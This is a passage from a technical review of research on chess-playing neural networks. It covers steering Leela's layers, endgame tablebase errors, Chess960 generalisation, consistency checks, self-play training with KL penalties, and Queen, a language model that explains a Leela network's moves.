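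**h**′ = **h** + α *L* **v**

*L* is the average length of the vectors in that layer, and α sets the strength. A negative α reduces the term's influence on the network. The best setting used the term for the opponent's threats at layer 13 with α = −0.5, so the added vector was half the average length.

Puzzle accuracy rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. To avoid a setting that suited only the test puzzles, the strength was selected on a random half of the 10,000 puzzles and accuracy was measured on the other half, with the split repeated 200 times. When the procedure could also choose among all of Stockfish's terms, it selected a safety-related term every time. Pushing in random directions raised accuracy much less.

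With the best setting, across all 10,000 puzzles, T82 solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. It also recovered 71.7% of the separate forgotten set, excluding puzzles that appeared in both sets.

The intervention changes the network's moves on forgotten puzzles, but it also helps on others. Of the 519 puzzles gained, only about 280 were forgotten. No layer had solved the remaining 240 or so, which means the network had no visible earlier solution to reject out of caution. Every puzzle has a strong move by design, usually a forcing one, so playing more aggressively in general should help even where the network had not found the answer.

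The safety terms might also reflect something simpler than safety, such as a preference for captures and checks, which would solve many puzzles too. Sandmann and colleagues measured how well each term separates captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Terms that separate them well also tend to steer well, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. Three of the four safety terms worked better than this relationship predicts. The fourth, the player's own king safety, barely exceeded the prediction and improved accuracy only in the last layers.

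Steering layer 2 toward exposing the enemy king raised accuracy to 92.1% and gives some further support to the idea of a late override. In the forgotten puzzles that steering recovered, the right move's probability in the middle layers stayed close to its level without steering, and about three quarters of the gain in log-odds came in the final layer. Steering therefore worked mainly by weakening the late drop rather than by helping the network find the move earlier.

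Changing the balance between attack and safety recovers most forgotten puzzles in the experiment, but this doesn't identify how T82 represents safety. Stockfish's terms are human approximations that describe the position after one move, and the network may use features that match none of them well. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge this and say they have no precise account of how the network implements the preference.

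### What the training search would have taught

Sandmann and colleagues also tested whether T82 could have learned to avoid the sacrifices from the searches it was trained on. They ran the original self-play search on every forgotten puzzle. The search gave the right move an average of 93.1% of the visits and made it the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles.

Training on this target would therefore have taught the network the right move if these positions had come up, but they most likely did not. The mistakes can't be explained by Miłosz and colleagues' argument that search visits are a poor guide for a player that doesn't search. T82 seems to have learned a preference that works in its training positions but leads to the wrong move in these rare ones.

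The last two layers can also be compared by their cross-entropy against the search, which is lower when a layer's policy is closer to the search.

| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Right move after layer 13, median | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| Right move at the output, median | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Cross-entropy after layer 13 | 1.72 | 1.03 |
| Cross-entropy at the output | 2.22 | 0.52 |

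The last layer moves the policy away from the target on forgotten puzzles and toward it on solved ones. Part of this difference comes from sorting the puzzles by whether the output was right. Still, the last layer helps on solved puzzles about as much as it hurts on forgotten ones, and there are nearly three times as many solved puzzles.

### How much search repairs the mistake

The full Leela engine can still find the sacrifice because its search eventually tries the move, and the value output usually rates the resulting position as good. A low policy probability delays the discovery by giving the move few early visits. To measure the delay, Sandmann and colleagues ran the engine on the forgotten puzzles with the normal policy and with the policy read after layer 13. Both versions used the full network's value output, and a puzzle counted as solved if the engine played the right first move.

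| Search budget, in nodes | Normal policy | Policy from layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

A search of only eight nodes recovers the correct move in more than half of the puzzles, and 128 nodes recover it in 92%. With the layer 13 policy, the engine needs less search to reach the same accuracy. On the solved puzzles, however, that policy finds only 76.7% of the moves without search (at one node), against 100% for the normal policy. It finds 98.6% at eight nodes, so the last layer's advantage on these puzzles is largest when Leela plays without search.

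### Caution in ordinary games

A bias against sacrifices may help a network win games even if it makes the network fail some puzzles. Most sacrifices in ordinary positions are mistakes, so it makes sense for a network that can't check every variation to give them a low probability. The last layer, where many of the correct moves found earlier are lost, also raises T82's rating by 598 points. That gain comes from everything the layer does, so it doesn't measure the value of caution, but it shows that the network would not play better if it stopped one layer earlier.

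With steering, T82 failed 129 puzzles that it had previously solved, even though puzzles favor aggression more than ordinary games do. Steering could therefore hurt its play in games much more. When Miłosz and colleagues trained BT4 further on puzzles, it recovered many of its near misses but became much weaker in games. That result doesn't apply directly to steering, because their training changed the whole network rather than pushing it in one direction. A tournament between T82 with and without steering would show whether its caution weakens its play in general or helps except in positions with a winning sacrifice.

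## Unfamiliar positions, Chess960 and exact endgames, 2021 to 2025

Ordinary games, and puzzles based on them, contain positions similar to those these networks trained on. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) distinguishes two levels of mastery. A "champion" gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, while an "expert" finds the best move in any legal position. A champion may play unusual positions badly and still win if it can avoid them.

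Tests with unusual positions remove that option. A network may fail such a test because it hasn't learned or doesn't apply a rule of chess, because it doesn't do a calculation the position requires, or because it follows a pattern that usually works but is misleading in that position.

### Endgames with three and four pieces

Computers have solved chess for positions with up to seven pieces. Endgame tablebases store the solutions, which give the result of every such position under perfect play. With a tablebase, researchers can grade a network's move exactly, without relying on Stockfish's evaluation.

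In *On the Road to Perfection?* (2021), Haque, Wei and Müller tested Leela on nine endgames with three or four pieces, including the kings. They used two networks from the T60 series, an older convolutional generation. The strong network was the best in the series up to May 2021, and the weak one had received only 60 training updates from a random start. A move counted as a mistake only if it changed the result, for example from a win to a draw, so winning slowly was not a mistake. The table shows the strong network's mistakes.

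| Endgame (plus kings) | Positions | Mistakes, policy alone | Error rate, policy alone | Mistakes, 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn against nothing | 8,596 | 5 | 0.06% | 0 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0.01% | 0 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 0.14% | 13 |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 0.15% | 36 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 0.24% | 196 |
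| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 0.25% | 46 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 0.44% | 423 |

The strong network made no mistakes with a queen or a rook against a lone king. Across all four-piece endgames, its policy alone made a mistake in about one position in 430, and search reduced this to about one in 29,000. The weak network's policy made a mistake in one position in ten. Even with search, the weak network made more than three times as many mistakes as the strong network did without search.

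The policy's mistakes were more common in rarer kinds of position. Only 3.4% of the queen-against-rook positions are draws, and the error rate in those was about 2%. The network may rely on patterns it saw often in training, but this is a guess, because Haque and colleagues counted how many positions of each kind exist in the tablebase, not how many came up in Leela's training games.

The queen-against-rook mistakes that remained with search were all in positions where checkmate is many moves away, which suggests missing calculation. Individual cases show other causes too. In one position, Black can check with the queen on g1, which wins, or on a1, which only draws. The policy slightly preferred a1, by 10.7% to 9.7%. The value output rated the position after the winning check much higher, so a few simulations corrected the choice, and looking just one move ahead would have been enough.

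In another position, White has a pawn one step from promotion and must move the king out of check. The network's policy and value outputs both favoured a king move that only draws, and the search needed about 12,000 simulations to find a winning one. In a pawn endgame, the policy narrowly preferred the winning pawn move, but a poor evaluation led searches of up to 1,600 simulations to switch to a king move that draws. The engine returned to the pawn move only at about 2,700 simulations.

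### Leela and Stockfish in the same endgames

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, a 2023 follow-up by Sadmine, Husna and Müller, compared Leela with Stockfish 15.1 and added samples of five-piece endgames. Without search, Leela spoiled 1.32% of winning positions and 1.07% of drawn ones, while Stockfish spoiled 1.47% and 1.67%. The researchers divided each endgame into wins and draws, and Leela had the lower error rate in 11 of the 14 four-piece groups but only 3 of the 12 five-piece groups.

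The comparison is weak evidence of which engine is better at endgames. Stockfish's network evaluates positions but doesn't output moves, so what the paper calls its policy is not equivalent to Leela's. The researchers also used a Stockfish option to limit its strength to a rating of 2850.

Leela's results differ sharply between the two studies. In rook against rook, its error rate was 0.01% in 2021 and 0.34% in 2023. With a queen against a lone king, it missed 173 of 18,081 wins in 2023, while the strong network of 2021 missed none. The later paper doesn't name the network it used, and the sets of positions also differ, so each study's error rates describe only the particular network it tested.

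Some of the mistakes would surprise a human player. With a queen and a rook against a single pawn, Leela's policy chose a move that gave up the win in 1.14% of winning positions. In half of those cases, White was attacking the pawn. Human players know that this endgame is trivial and can check whether a capture is safe. A policy network has to choose its move in a single forward pass, and such lopsided positions are presumably rare in its training games because the players have little left to play for.

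With 400 nodes of search, both engines made far fewer mistakes in the four groups that Sadmine and colleagues retested. No comparable test of BT4 or DeepMind's transformers seems to have appeared, so it is unclear how much the newer networks have improved.

### Does a network know the rules on a board it has never seen?

The program of Ruoss and colleagues chooses only among legal moves, so its networks never have to distinguish legal moves from illegal ones. In October 2025, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár removed this restriction in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. Their network can choose any of the 1,968 possible moves, including any that are illegal in the current position.

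Before training, they removed about 2.5 million boards that can arise only after a pawn promotion. On these boards, a player had either more pieces of one type than at the start, such as three white queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network on such boards and on even stranger ones.

| Test positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's top move | Among Stockfish's top three |
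|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 79.5% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 87.2% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 39.5% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 45.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 52.2% |
| Up to 15 white knights and 4 rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

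The researchers call the network's generalization "compositional", meaning that it combines learned parts to handle new arrangements. For example, a network that has learned how a queen moves, that other pieces block it and that the king must not be left in check can apply these rules to each of three queens. The high share of legal moves is good evidence of this kind of generalization, because a network that had only memorised typical boards could not be expected to play legally in such positions.

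The network still follows some rules less reliably than others. On the unusual puzzles, it made only four illegal moves, each of which moved a pinned piece and would have exposed the network's king. It followed the rule in the other 338 puzzles with a pinned piece, so it has learned the rule but doesn't apply it every time. On the boards full of knights, Black has only a king, so White can't be in check or have a pinned piece. The illegal moves there must break simpler rules, such as how a piece moves or that it can't land on a piece of its own side.

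Following the rules did not make the network's moves good. On the knight boards, only 13.8% of its moves were among Stockfish's top ten, about the share expected from choosing at random among 70 legal moves. Adding extra pieces hurt the network's play much less in puzzles than in other positions, probably because each puzzle has a single clearly best move.

### Playing Chess960

In Chess960, the pieces on the back rank start in a shuffled order, the same for both players. The king must start between the rooks, and each player's bishops must start on squares of opposite colours. The usual rules otherwise apply, with special provisions for castling. Opening theory is of little use, but general principles still apply.

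Agreement with Stockfish is a poor measure of quality in these starting positions, because several first moves are often about equally good. The network's choice of moves is more informative. It advanced the d-pawn or the c-pawn two squares in 72% of the 959 positions, while Stockfish did so in 28% and varied its choice much more. These are common opening moves in standard chess, and the network seems to have learned a misleading pattern, playing them even when the pieces behind the pawns had changed.

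Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play 500 games of each variant against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It scored 61% in standard chess and 36% in Chess960. A lack of opening theory can't fully explain the lower score, because a full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 games. The positions that followed were evidently still unfamiliar enough to weaken the network's play.

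Illegal moves may account for some of the drop. The share of legal moves fell from 99.92% to 99.36%. Over a game of 40 moves, that raises the chance of at least one illegal attempt from about 3% to 23%. If an illegal move forfeits the game, the network could lose many points even if its legal moves were no weaker.

On Lichess, the network was rated 1550 in standard bullet chess, where each player has a minute or two, and 1571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues conclude that it plays the two almost equally well against Lichess opponents. They suggest that people also depend on familiar openings and so play worse in Chess960, while Stockfish searches the same way in both. That is plausible, but the ratings don't show it. They come from separate rating pools, with the network playing 100 games in each, and its Chess960 opponents had an average rating of 2041, compared with 1572 in bullet.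 Its opponents were human in 57% of the Chess960 games but only 14% of the bullet games.

Horde is even further from standard chess. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black has to capture them all. The network won 76 of 500 games against weakened versions of an engine built for chess variants, 31 as White and 45 as Black. (The paper's text gives 76 as the number of wins as Black, but its table and overall score show that this is the total.) As Black, the network could make some progress by capturing undefended pieces, as it would in ordinary chess. Neither its training nor its input included the changed objective.

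The network was weak overall, solving only 58.8% of ordinary puzzles from start to finish, so these results may not hold for stronger networks. It had the same number of parameters as DeepMind's largest transformer, but it was trained on best moves instead of move values and processed about one sixteenth as many examples in training. DeepMind's network might lose less strength in Chess960, or it might lose more if its extra training mainly taught it patterns specific to standard chess.

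### Human concepts inside DeepMind's largest network

In the other study from October 2025, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues trained probes to detect six strategic concepts in the internal state of DeepMind's 270-million-parameter network. One of these concepts is the knight outpost, a knight on an advanced square from which enemy pawns can't drive it away.

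The standard positions came from a test suite of 1,500 that experts had labelled by concept. For Chess960, players rated above 2200 labelled 240 new positions, 40 for each concept. The table gives the accuracy of the best of three kinds of probe, all trained only on standard positions.

| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Advancing the f-, g- and h-pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
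| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Advancing the a-, b- and c-pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |

The paper's abstract reports a drop of 10–20%, but the detailed results show drops of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across all three kinds of probe, averaging about 7.6. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and lacks an abstract understanding of the concepts.

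The drop could also come from the probes, which were trained only on standard positions and may have learned to use incidental features of that test suite. Different people also selected and labelled the Chess960 positions. A useful control would be to have the same experts label a new set of standard positions. If accuracy fell on those as well, the shuffled back rank would not be the cause. Training the probes on Chess960 positions did not reliably help, but 40 examples of each concept are very few for a probe that takes 1,024 numbers as input.

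Lomasov and colleagues also found that the concepts become harder to read in deeper layers, with accuracy falling from typically 70–85% in layers 2 to 5 to 50–65% by layer 15. They take this to mean that the network's processing becomes less human as it gets closer to a decision. A simpler possibility is that the network uses the information early and then discards it. Two of the three kinds of probe read only the token for the move under evaluation, and by the last layers that token needs to hold little more than the move's estimated value. Unlike Jenner and colleagues, they did not use an untrained network for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the early accuracy comes from the board itself rather than from training.

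### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

The findings of compositional generalization in one study and memorised patterns in the other are compatible. The evidence for composition comes mainly from legal moves, which a network can find by applying the same few rules to each piece, whereas the evidence for memorisation comes from strategic concepts, which depend on interactions among many pieces. A network could identify a knight's legal moves correctly and still evaluate a knight outpost partly by how closely the surrounding position resembles positions in its training data.

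The network that Mészáros and colleagues trained is also much weaker than DeepMind's and had a different training target. Neither study ran the other's test. Lomasov and colleagues write that the play of DeepMind's network collapses in Chess960, but they played no games to measure this. DeepMind's smallest network plays Chess960 poorly, which makes a large drop plausible for the biggest one but doesn't show how large it would be.

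### Evaluations that contradict each other

Consistency tests can expose errors even when nobody knows the correct evaluation. If two positions must have the same value and an engine rates them differently, at least one rating is wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied such tests to Leela's evaluations, which run from −1 to +1. In the main tests, Leela searched 400 nodes per position.

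When a player has only one legal move, playing it shouldn't change the evaluation. Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.1 in 0.4% of such cases, which suggests that the engine had not fully calculated the consequences of the forced move.

Rotating or reflecting the board caused more trouble. Without pawns or castling rights, the board's orientation doesn't affect the result, but the network's evaluations differed by more than 0.1 between orientations in 6.1% of 200,000 randomly generated positions. The network apparently learned patterns tied to particular squares, which mislead it when the same arrangement appears elsewhere. Left–right reflection also moves a king from the e-file to the d-file, where standard castling is impossible. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which used this reflection to test language models, therefore removed castling rights in 349 of 500 pairs of positions.

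Leela did best when the researchers swapped the two players' positions, largely because it flips the board for the side to move. Differences exceeded 0.1 in only 0.07% of cases.

Only one of the tests also covered Leela without search. In it, Fluri and colleagues evaluated a position, played the engine's recommended move and evaluated the new position. If the move is the best one, the two evaluations should be about the same.

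| Search nodes | Evaluation changes by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 32.9% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 7.7% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| 3,200 | 0.5% | below 0.01% |

Without search, the evaluation changed by more than a quarter of the scale in about one position in 31. The value output may have been wrong, or the policy may have recommended a bad move, in which case the fall in evaluation was correct. Either way, the network failed to account for the consequences of its own move. Searching 100 nodes removed nearly all of these large changes.

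### Positions chosen to mislead

Random testing can miss rare weaknesses, so Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm. It repeatedly altered and recombined pawnless positions, keeping those where Leela's evaluation changed most when the board was rotated 180 degrees. Even with Leela searching 1,600 nodes, the algorithm raised the share of positions with evaluation differences above 0.5 from 0.05% in random testing to between 0.2% and 0.5%.

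Zhou and Riis constructed a chess position that imitates Nim, a game in which players take turns removing counters from heaps. Whoever has to move on the right side of the board loses, so the players use up their spare pawn moves on the left, and the first to run out loses. The policy of a T60 Leela network gave 50.4% probability to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one. Zhou and Riis connect this error with parity, whether a number is odd or even, which is hard for neural networks to learn because changing any single item reverses the answer. The policy failed because it did not calculate, and search corrected the error within a few nodes.

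In a second position, White can force mate by sacrificing the queen on g8 and then playing the knight to f7. The policy gave 61% to the immediate knight move and 16% to the queen sacrifice. The knight move is part of the solution but comes too early, an error a network might make if it recognised the mating pattern without working out the move order. The search found the mate after 15 nodes.

In a third position, from a game against Stockfish, White has a forced mate in five. The policy preferred a check on a5, and Leela still missed the mate after searching more than a million nodes. The value output contributed by rating the check and the mating move almost equally. These three positions were selected, so they show that such blind spots exist but not how common they are.

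Results from Go are a stronger reason not to rely on search to correct a network's mistakes. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent that exploits weaknesses in KataGo, a leading Go program. The paper examines five positions from games KataGo lost while using a million search visits, and in all five KataGo still chose a losing move. None of the chess tests used an opponent trained to beat the network. A network that plays without search would be an easier target for such an opponent, because it could not use search to correct its mistakes.

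## Training a network for play without search, 2025 to 2026

Forced mates show where a network without search begins to fail. Miłosz and colleagues tested BT4's policy on 20,000 positions for each length from mate in one to mate in four, and on 4,465 positions in which the mate takes exactly five moves. They counted a position as solved only if every move BT4 chose preserved the forced mate.

| Mate in | Solved from start to finish | First move found (estimate) |
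|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 99% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 94% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75% |

The estimates come from dividing neighbouring figures. To solve a mate in five, BT4 has to find the first move and then solve the remaining mate in four, so its accuracy on the first move is about 58.0/77.2, or 75%. This assumes that the remaining mates in four are as hard for BT4 as those in the test. They could be easier, because BT4 reaches them only in puzzles where it found the first move, and its true accuracy on that move would then be below 75%.

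Longer solutions also have more moves to get wrong, which explains a small part of the decline. If BT4 found each move 99% of the time, it would still solve about 95% of the mates in five, so the first move of a long mate must itself be harder to find. Cruz found little sign of look-ahead in T82 beyond the seventh move (counting both players' moves), where a mate in four ends, yet BT4 seems to find the first move of most mates in five. BT4 may look further ahead than T82, or the first move may often be a check or sacrifice that a heuristic can suggest.

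Lin and colleagues tested the same version of BT4 and got similar results on mates in up to four, but it scored 70.7% on mates in five. They don't say whether the network had to find the whole solution. If they scored only the first move, their figures for mates in two to five would all be within six points of the estimates in the table.

### Self-play with one evaluation per move

BT4 learned to imitate a search, which prepared it poorly for playing without one. Miłosz and colleagues therefore trained it further on games it played against itself without search, using the game results as the reward.

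They ran 1,024 games at a time. In each position *s*, the program samples a move *a* from the policy, plays it and evaluates the new position *s*′. If *v* is the expected score of the side to move, meaning its winning chance plus half its drawing chance, the advantage of the move is:

*A*(*s*, *a*) = [1 − *v*(*s*′)] − *v*(*s*)

Suppose the network predicts a score of 0.60 for the player before the move and 0.30 for the opponent after it. The player's predicted score after the move is 1 − 0.30, or 0.70. The advantage is 0.70 − 0.60, or +0.10, so training raises the probability of that move. A negative advantage lowers it. The program updates the network each time all the games have advanced by one move. A full run had 2,000 updates and used about 2 million moves.

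Training of this kind can narrow a policy too quickly. The network keeps raising the probability of whatever currently looks best, and a winning move that it no longer samples can't earn a reward. The usual remedy is an entropy bonus, which rewards the network for spreading its probability over all the legal moves. Most legal moves are bad, so the bonus wastes much of the exploration.

Miłosz and colleagues instead penalised the network for dropping moves that the original BT4 considered plausible. With *P* as the policy in training and *P*₀ as the original policy, the loss for the policy is:

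loss = − *A*(*s*, *a*) log *P*(*a* | *s*) + β Σ *P*₀(*b* | *s*) log [*P*₀(*b* | *s*) / *P*(*b* | *s*)]

The sum runs over all legal moves *b*, and β sets the strength of the penalty. This sum is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies agree. The reverse KL, which is more common in training language models, swaps *P* and *P*₀. The difference matters when a policy's probability for a move starts to fall toward zero. The table uses an invented position in which the original policy gave two moves probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30.

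| New probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 1.46 | 0.35 |

The forward KL keeps growing as the second move's probability approaches zero. The reverse KL never exceeds 0.36 here, so a strong enough reward can outweigh it and lead the network to drop the move. Neither penalty encourages the network to try moves that the original policy considered very unlikely. Such moves add almost nothing to the forward KL because *P*₀ is close to zero.

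The original policy suits this purpose because the breadth it inherited from search gives training a useful list of moves to try.

Miłosz and colleagues ran each version of the training twice, once with the program sampling moves directly from the policy and once with adaptive sampling, which is sharper when the value output is confident about the result. In one endgame, only one of 24 legal moves gives mate. The original policy assigns that move a probability of 68.7% and assigns 26.6% to a check that doesn't mate, but with adaptive sampling the program plays the mate practically every time.

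### Modest gains

The table gives accuracy on 100,000 puzzles and on 20,000 harder ones, and playing strength relative to the original BT4. The margin of error is about 8 Elo points for self-play and 0.15 percentage points for the larger set of puzzles.

| Further training | Sampling | Puzzles | Puzzles rated 2400+ | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original BT4) | – | 93.85% | 60.01% | 0 |
| Self-play, no penalty | Direct | 94.04% | 60.80% | −0.5 |
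| Self-play, no penalty | Adaptive | 94.06% | 60.50% | +9.8 |
| Self-play, entropy bonus | Direct | 94.00% | 60.47% | +6.6 |
| Self-play, entropy bonus | Adaptive | 94.90% | 62.30% | −5.8 |
| Self-play, reverse KL | Direct | 94.78% | 62.53% | +9.6 |
| Self-play, reverse KL | Adaptive | 94.83% | 62.67% | +16.2 |
| Self-play, forward KL | Direct | 94.72% | 62.21% | +16.6 |
| Self-play, forward KL | Adaptive | 94.87% | 62.67% | +11.7 |
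| Puzzle solutions only | – | 96.80% | 67.95% | −258.0 |

With the forward KL, puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9% in one network, and strength rose by at most about 17 Elo in another. The second network won 361 games against the original, drew 318 and lost 321, a score of 52%. Even this small gain may be an overestimate, because it is the best of many configurations, as Miłosz and colleagues point out, and they trained each configuration only once. The reverse KL did about as well, so the results don't show that the direction of the penalty matters for strength.

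Accuracy on mates in four rose from 77.2% to 81.4% with the forward KL penalty. But self-play with direct sampling and no penalty reached 80.7%, so most of that gain doesn't depend on the penalty.

The penalty has a much clearer effect on variety. There are 197,281 possible lines for the first two moves by each side. Under the original policy, about 22,000 of these lines cover 95% of the probability. After training with direct sampling, the number falls to 1,600 with the forward KL and 640 with the reverse KL. Without a penalty or bonus, a single line has 99.9% of the probability.

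That collapse does little harm in policy-only play, where the program always plays the top move anyway. It would matter more if training continued, because a network that tries only one line has no other lines to compare it with. Much longer training runs would show whether the variety that the forward KL preserves eventually makes the network stronger.

### Better at puzzles, worse at games

For the control in the last row of the results table, Miłosz and colleagues trained the original BT4 on puzzle solutions for the same 2,000 updates, after removing the test puzzles from the training set. This improved puzzle accuracy almost three times as much as the best self-play run did. But the retrained network lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original, winning 169 and drawing 101.

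Miłosz and colleagues blame the training positions, which came from a fixed outside collection rather than the network's own games. That can't be the whole explanation, since DeepMind's transformers also learned from other players' games and play well. The lack of ordinary positions, in which no tactic works, probably did more harm. The control also differs from self-play because it learned from given answers instead of results. Training BT4 the same way on good moves from ordinary positions would separate these causes.

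Self-play can produce a similar mismatch between puzzle accuracy and playing strength. With direct sampling and an entropy bonus 100 times the weight used for the forward KL, the network still solved 83.1% of DeepMind's 10,000 puzzles, but it lost 933 of 1,000 games to the original and was rated 576 Elo points lower. Leela's older convolutional policy solved slightly fewer of those puzzles, 82.1%, but Monroe and colleagues rated it only 278 points below BT4, about 300 points above the self-play network.

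The entropy bonus probably does this damage by flattening the policy. A puzzle has one move that stands out, and it can remain the most probable even when the probabilities move closer together. In an ordinary position the best moves are already nearly equal, so a flatter policy can easily rank a worse one first.

### Which puzzles the network recovered

To find out which mistakes self-play had corrected, Miłosz and colleagues examined every position in the 100,000 puzzles where it was the solver's turn. The original BT4 chose a wrong move in 6,840 of these 231,739 positions. The table groups these mistakes by the probability BT4 gave the correct move.

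| Original probability of the solution | Positions | Recovered after training |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 390 | 0% |
| 5–15% | 1,345 | about 4% |
| 15–30% | 2,897 | 21–22% |
| Above 30% | 2,208 | about 41% |

Training tended to recover solutions that BT4 had nearly chosen. BT4's first choice had led the correct move by a median of 6.5 percentage points in the positions that training fixed, compared with 24 points in those it didn't. Training recovered 29% of the solutions that BT4 had ranked second, 11% of those ranked third, and none of those ranked sixth or lower.

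This pattern fits the training method, which can reward a move only after the program samples it. Sampling the move once may be enough if the value output rates the resulting position as winning. In one puzzle, BT4's policy ranks a winning queen sacrifice only third, but the value output gives the player an expected score of 100% after the sacrifice and at most 62% after the alternatives. Self-play would give the sacrifice a large positive advantage the first time the program sampled it.

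The 5% cutoff is probably not a fixed limit. A move with a probability of 3% still comes up about once in 33 attempts, and a run of 2,000 updates is short. In some of the near misses, the middle layers may find the move and the last layer may demote it, as in T82's forgotten puzzles. Miłosz and colleagues suspect this, but they didn't examine BT4's layers.

The version trained with the forward KL and adaptive sampling solved 1,405 puzzles that the original network had failed, but it failed 383 that the original had solved. These losses also came where the original's choice between moves was close. In the more than 200,000 positions where the original's first choice led by over 60 percentage points, the new network never replaced a correct move with a wrong one.

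### Refining one line in a fixed number of steps

Some researchers have given the network several passes over a position but no search tree. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, trained a small network, DiffuSearch, to write out the next four moves, two for each side, and the three positions between them. The text starts as noise. In each of 20 steps, the network predicts all of the text, and the program keeps the most probable predictions and turns the rest back into noise, keeping more each time. It then plays the first of the four moves.

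The network can use the later moves and positions while it is still revising the first move, so it can change its choice if the continuation goes badly. Ye and colleagues trained DiffuSearch on Stockfish's best moves for both sides and compared it with ordinary transformers trained on the same 100,000 games. They calculated Elo ratings on their own scale.

| Method | Elo | Puzzle accuracy |
|---|---|---|
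| Transformer, best move | 1467 | 20.8% |
| Transformer, move values | 1521 | 24.3% |
| Transformer with MCTS, 100 simulations | 1469 | 20.7% |
| DiffuSearch | 1995 | 58.5% |
| Stockfish 16, 0.05 seconds per legal move | 2689 | 99.1% |

Ye and colleagues present DiffuSearch as a viable alternative to explicit search, but they compare it with a very weak search. That search added only 2 Elo points to the best-move transformer, while AlphaZero's adds 693 to its policy network. The value network guiding it was rated only 1078, so its evaluations probably made the search worse as often as they improved it. DiffuSearch is also much weaker than the strongest networks. DeepMind's smallest transformer, which is similar in size but was trained on 100 times as many games, solves about 86% of the same puzzles.

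In training runs with 10,000 games, a transformer that predicted only the next move chose the same move as Stockfish in 22.1% of test positions. DiffuSearch did so in 15.1% when it predicted future moves without the positions between them, and in 41.3% when it predicted the positions too. An ordinary transformer that wrote the same moves and positions from left to right reached 27.4%. DiffuSearch evidently needs to represent the board after each move and benefits from being able to revise its first move after predicting later ones.

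DiffuSearch follows one continuation at a time instead of exploring a tree, but it makes 20 forward passes over a growing line, so it doesn't meet this report's definition of play without search. *Learning to Plan via Supervised Contrastive Learning and Strategic Interpolation* (2025), by Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues, trains a network to arrange positions in an abstract space according to their value, and the program chooses moves by navigating that space. Miłosz and colleagues group both methods as fixed, shallow procedures that replace tree search.

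### Queen, a language model that reads Leela's internal state

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) uses a language model to put a Leela network's chess knowledge into words. The system, Queen, writes an analysis of a position that includes a move, a line of best play and an evaluation.

The Leela network, BT5, has 240 million parameters. The language model, SmolLM3, has 3 billion parameters and little chess training. Additional attention layers let SmolLM3 draw on BT5's vectors for the 64 squares while it writes each word. These layers read from every stage of BT5, so the language model can use intermediate results as well as the final ones.

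Bhaskar and colleagues first trained only the connection and new word tokens for the squares and pieces, using questions about the board, such as which pieces stood on a file or which checks were available. Some questions were about the current position, and others were about the position after a given sequence of up to eight moves. Queen's accuracy was 99.97% on questions about where the pieces are now and 96.1% on questions about how they could move or interact in a future position.

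The model then learned to write explanations from about 8,400 examples by GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose language model. Seven rounds of further training followed, each with the same steps:

1. The model proposes three moves in a position and analyses the position after each one.
2. A second language model combines the three analyses into an explanation of the original position.
3. The program discards the explanation if Stockfish finds its main line worse than the one the model gave at first.
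4. The model trains on the remaining explanations, so that it can write them directly.

This is AlphaZero's training loop with written analysis in place of visit counts. But Stockfish supplies a move when all three of the model's proposals are bad, so the improvement doesn't come from the model alone.

Queen's rating rose from 1782 before these rounds to 2697 after them. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol 2071. Each rating comes from only 32 games, four against each of eight engines. Bhaskar and colleagues tied the scale to Lichess ratings. Under the Elo formula, Queen's rating has a margin of error of roughly 150 points. The overall rise is too large to be chance, but a drop from 2539 to 2434 along the way could be. Bhaskar and colleagues describe Queen's level as that of a typical grandmaster because the median grandmaster has a Lichess blitz rating of 2730. However, Queen played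 only engines, and DeepMind's transformer had a very different Lichess rating against people than against bots.

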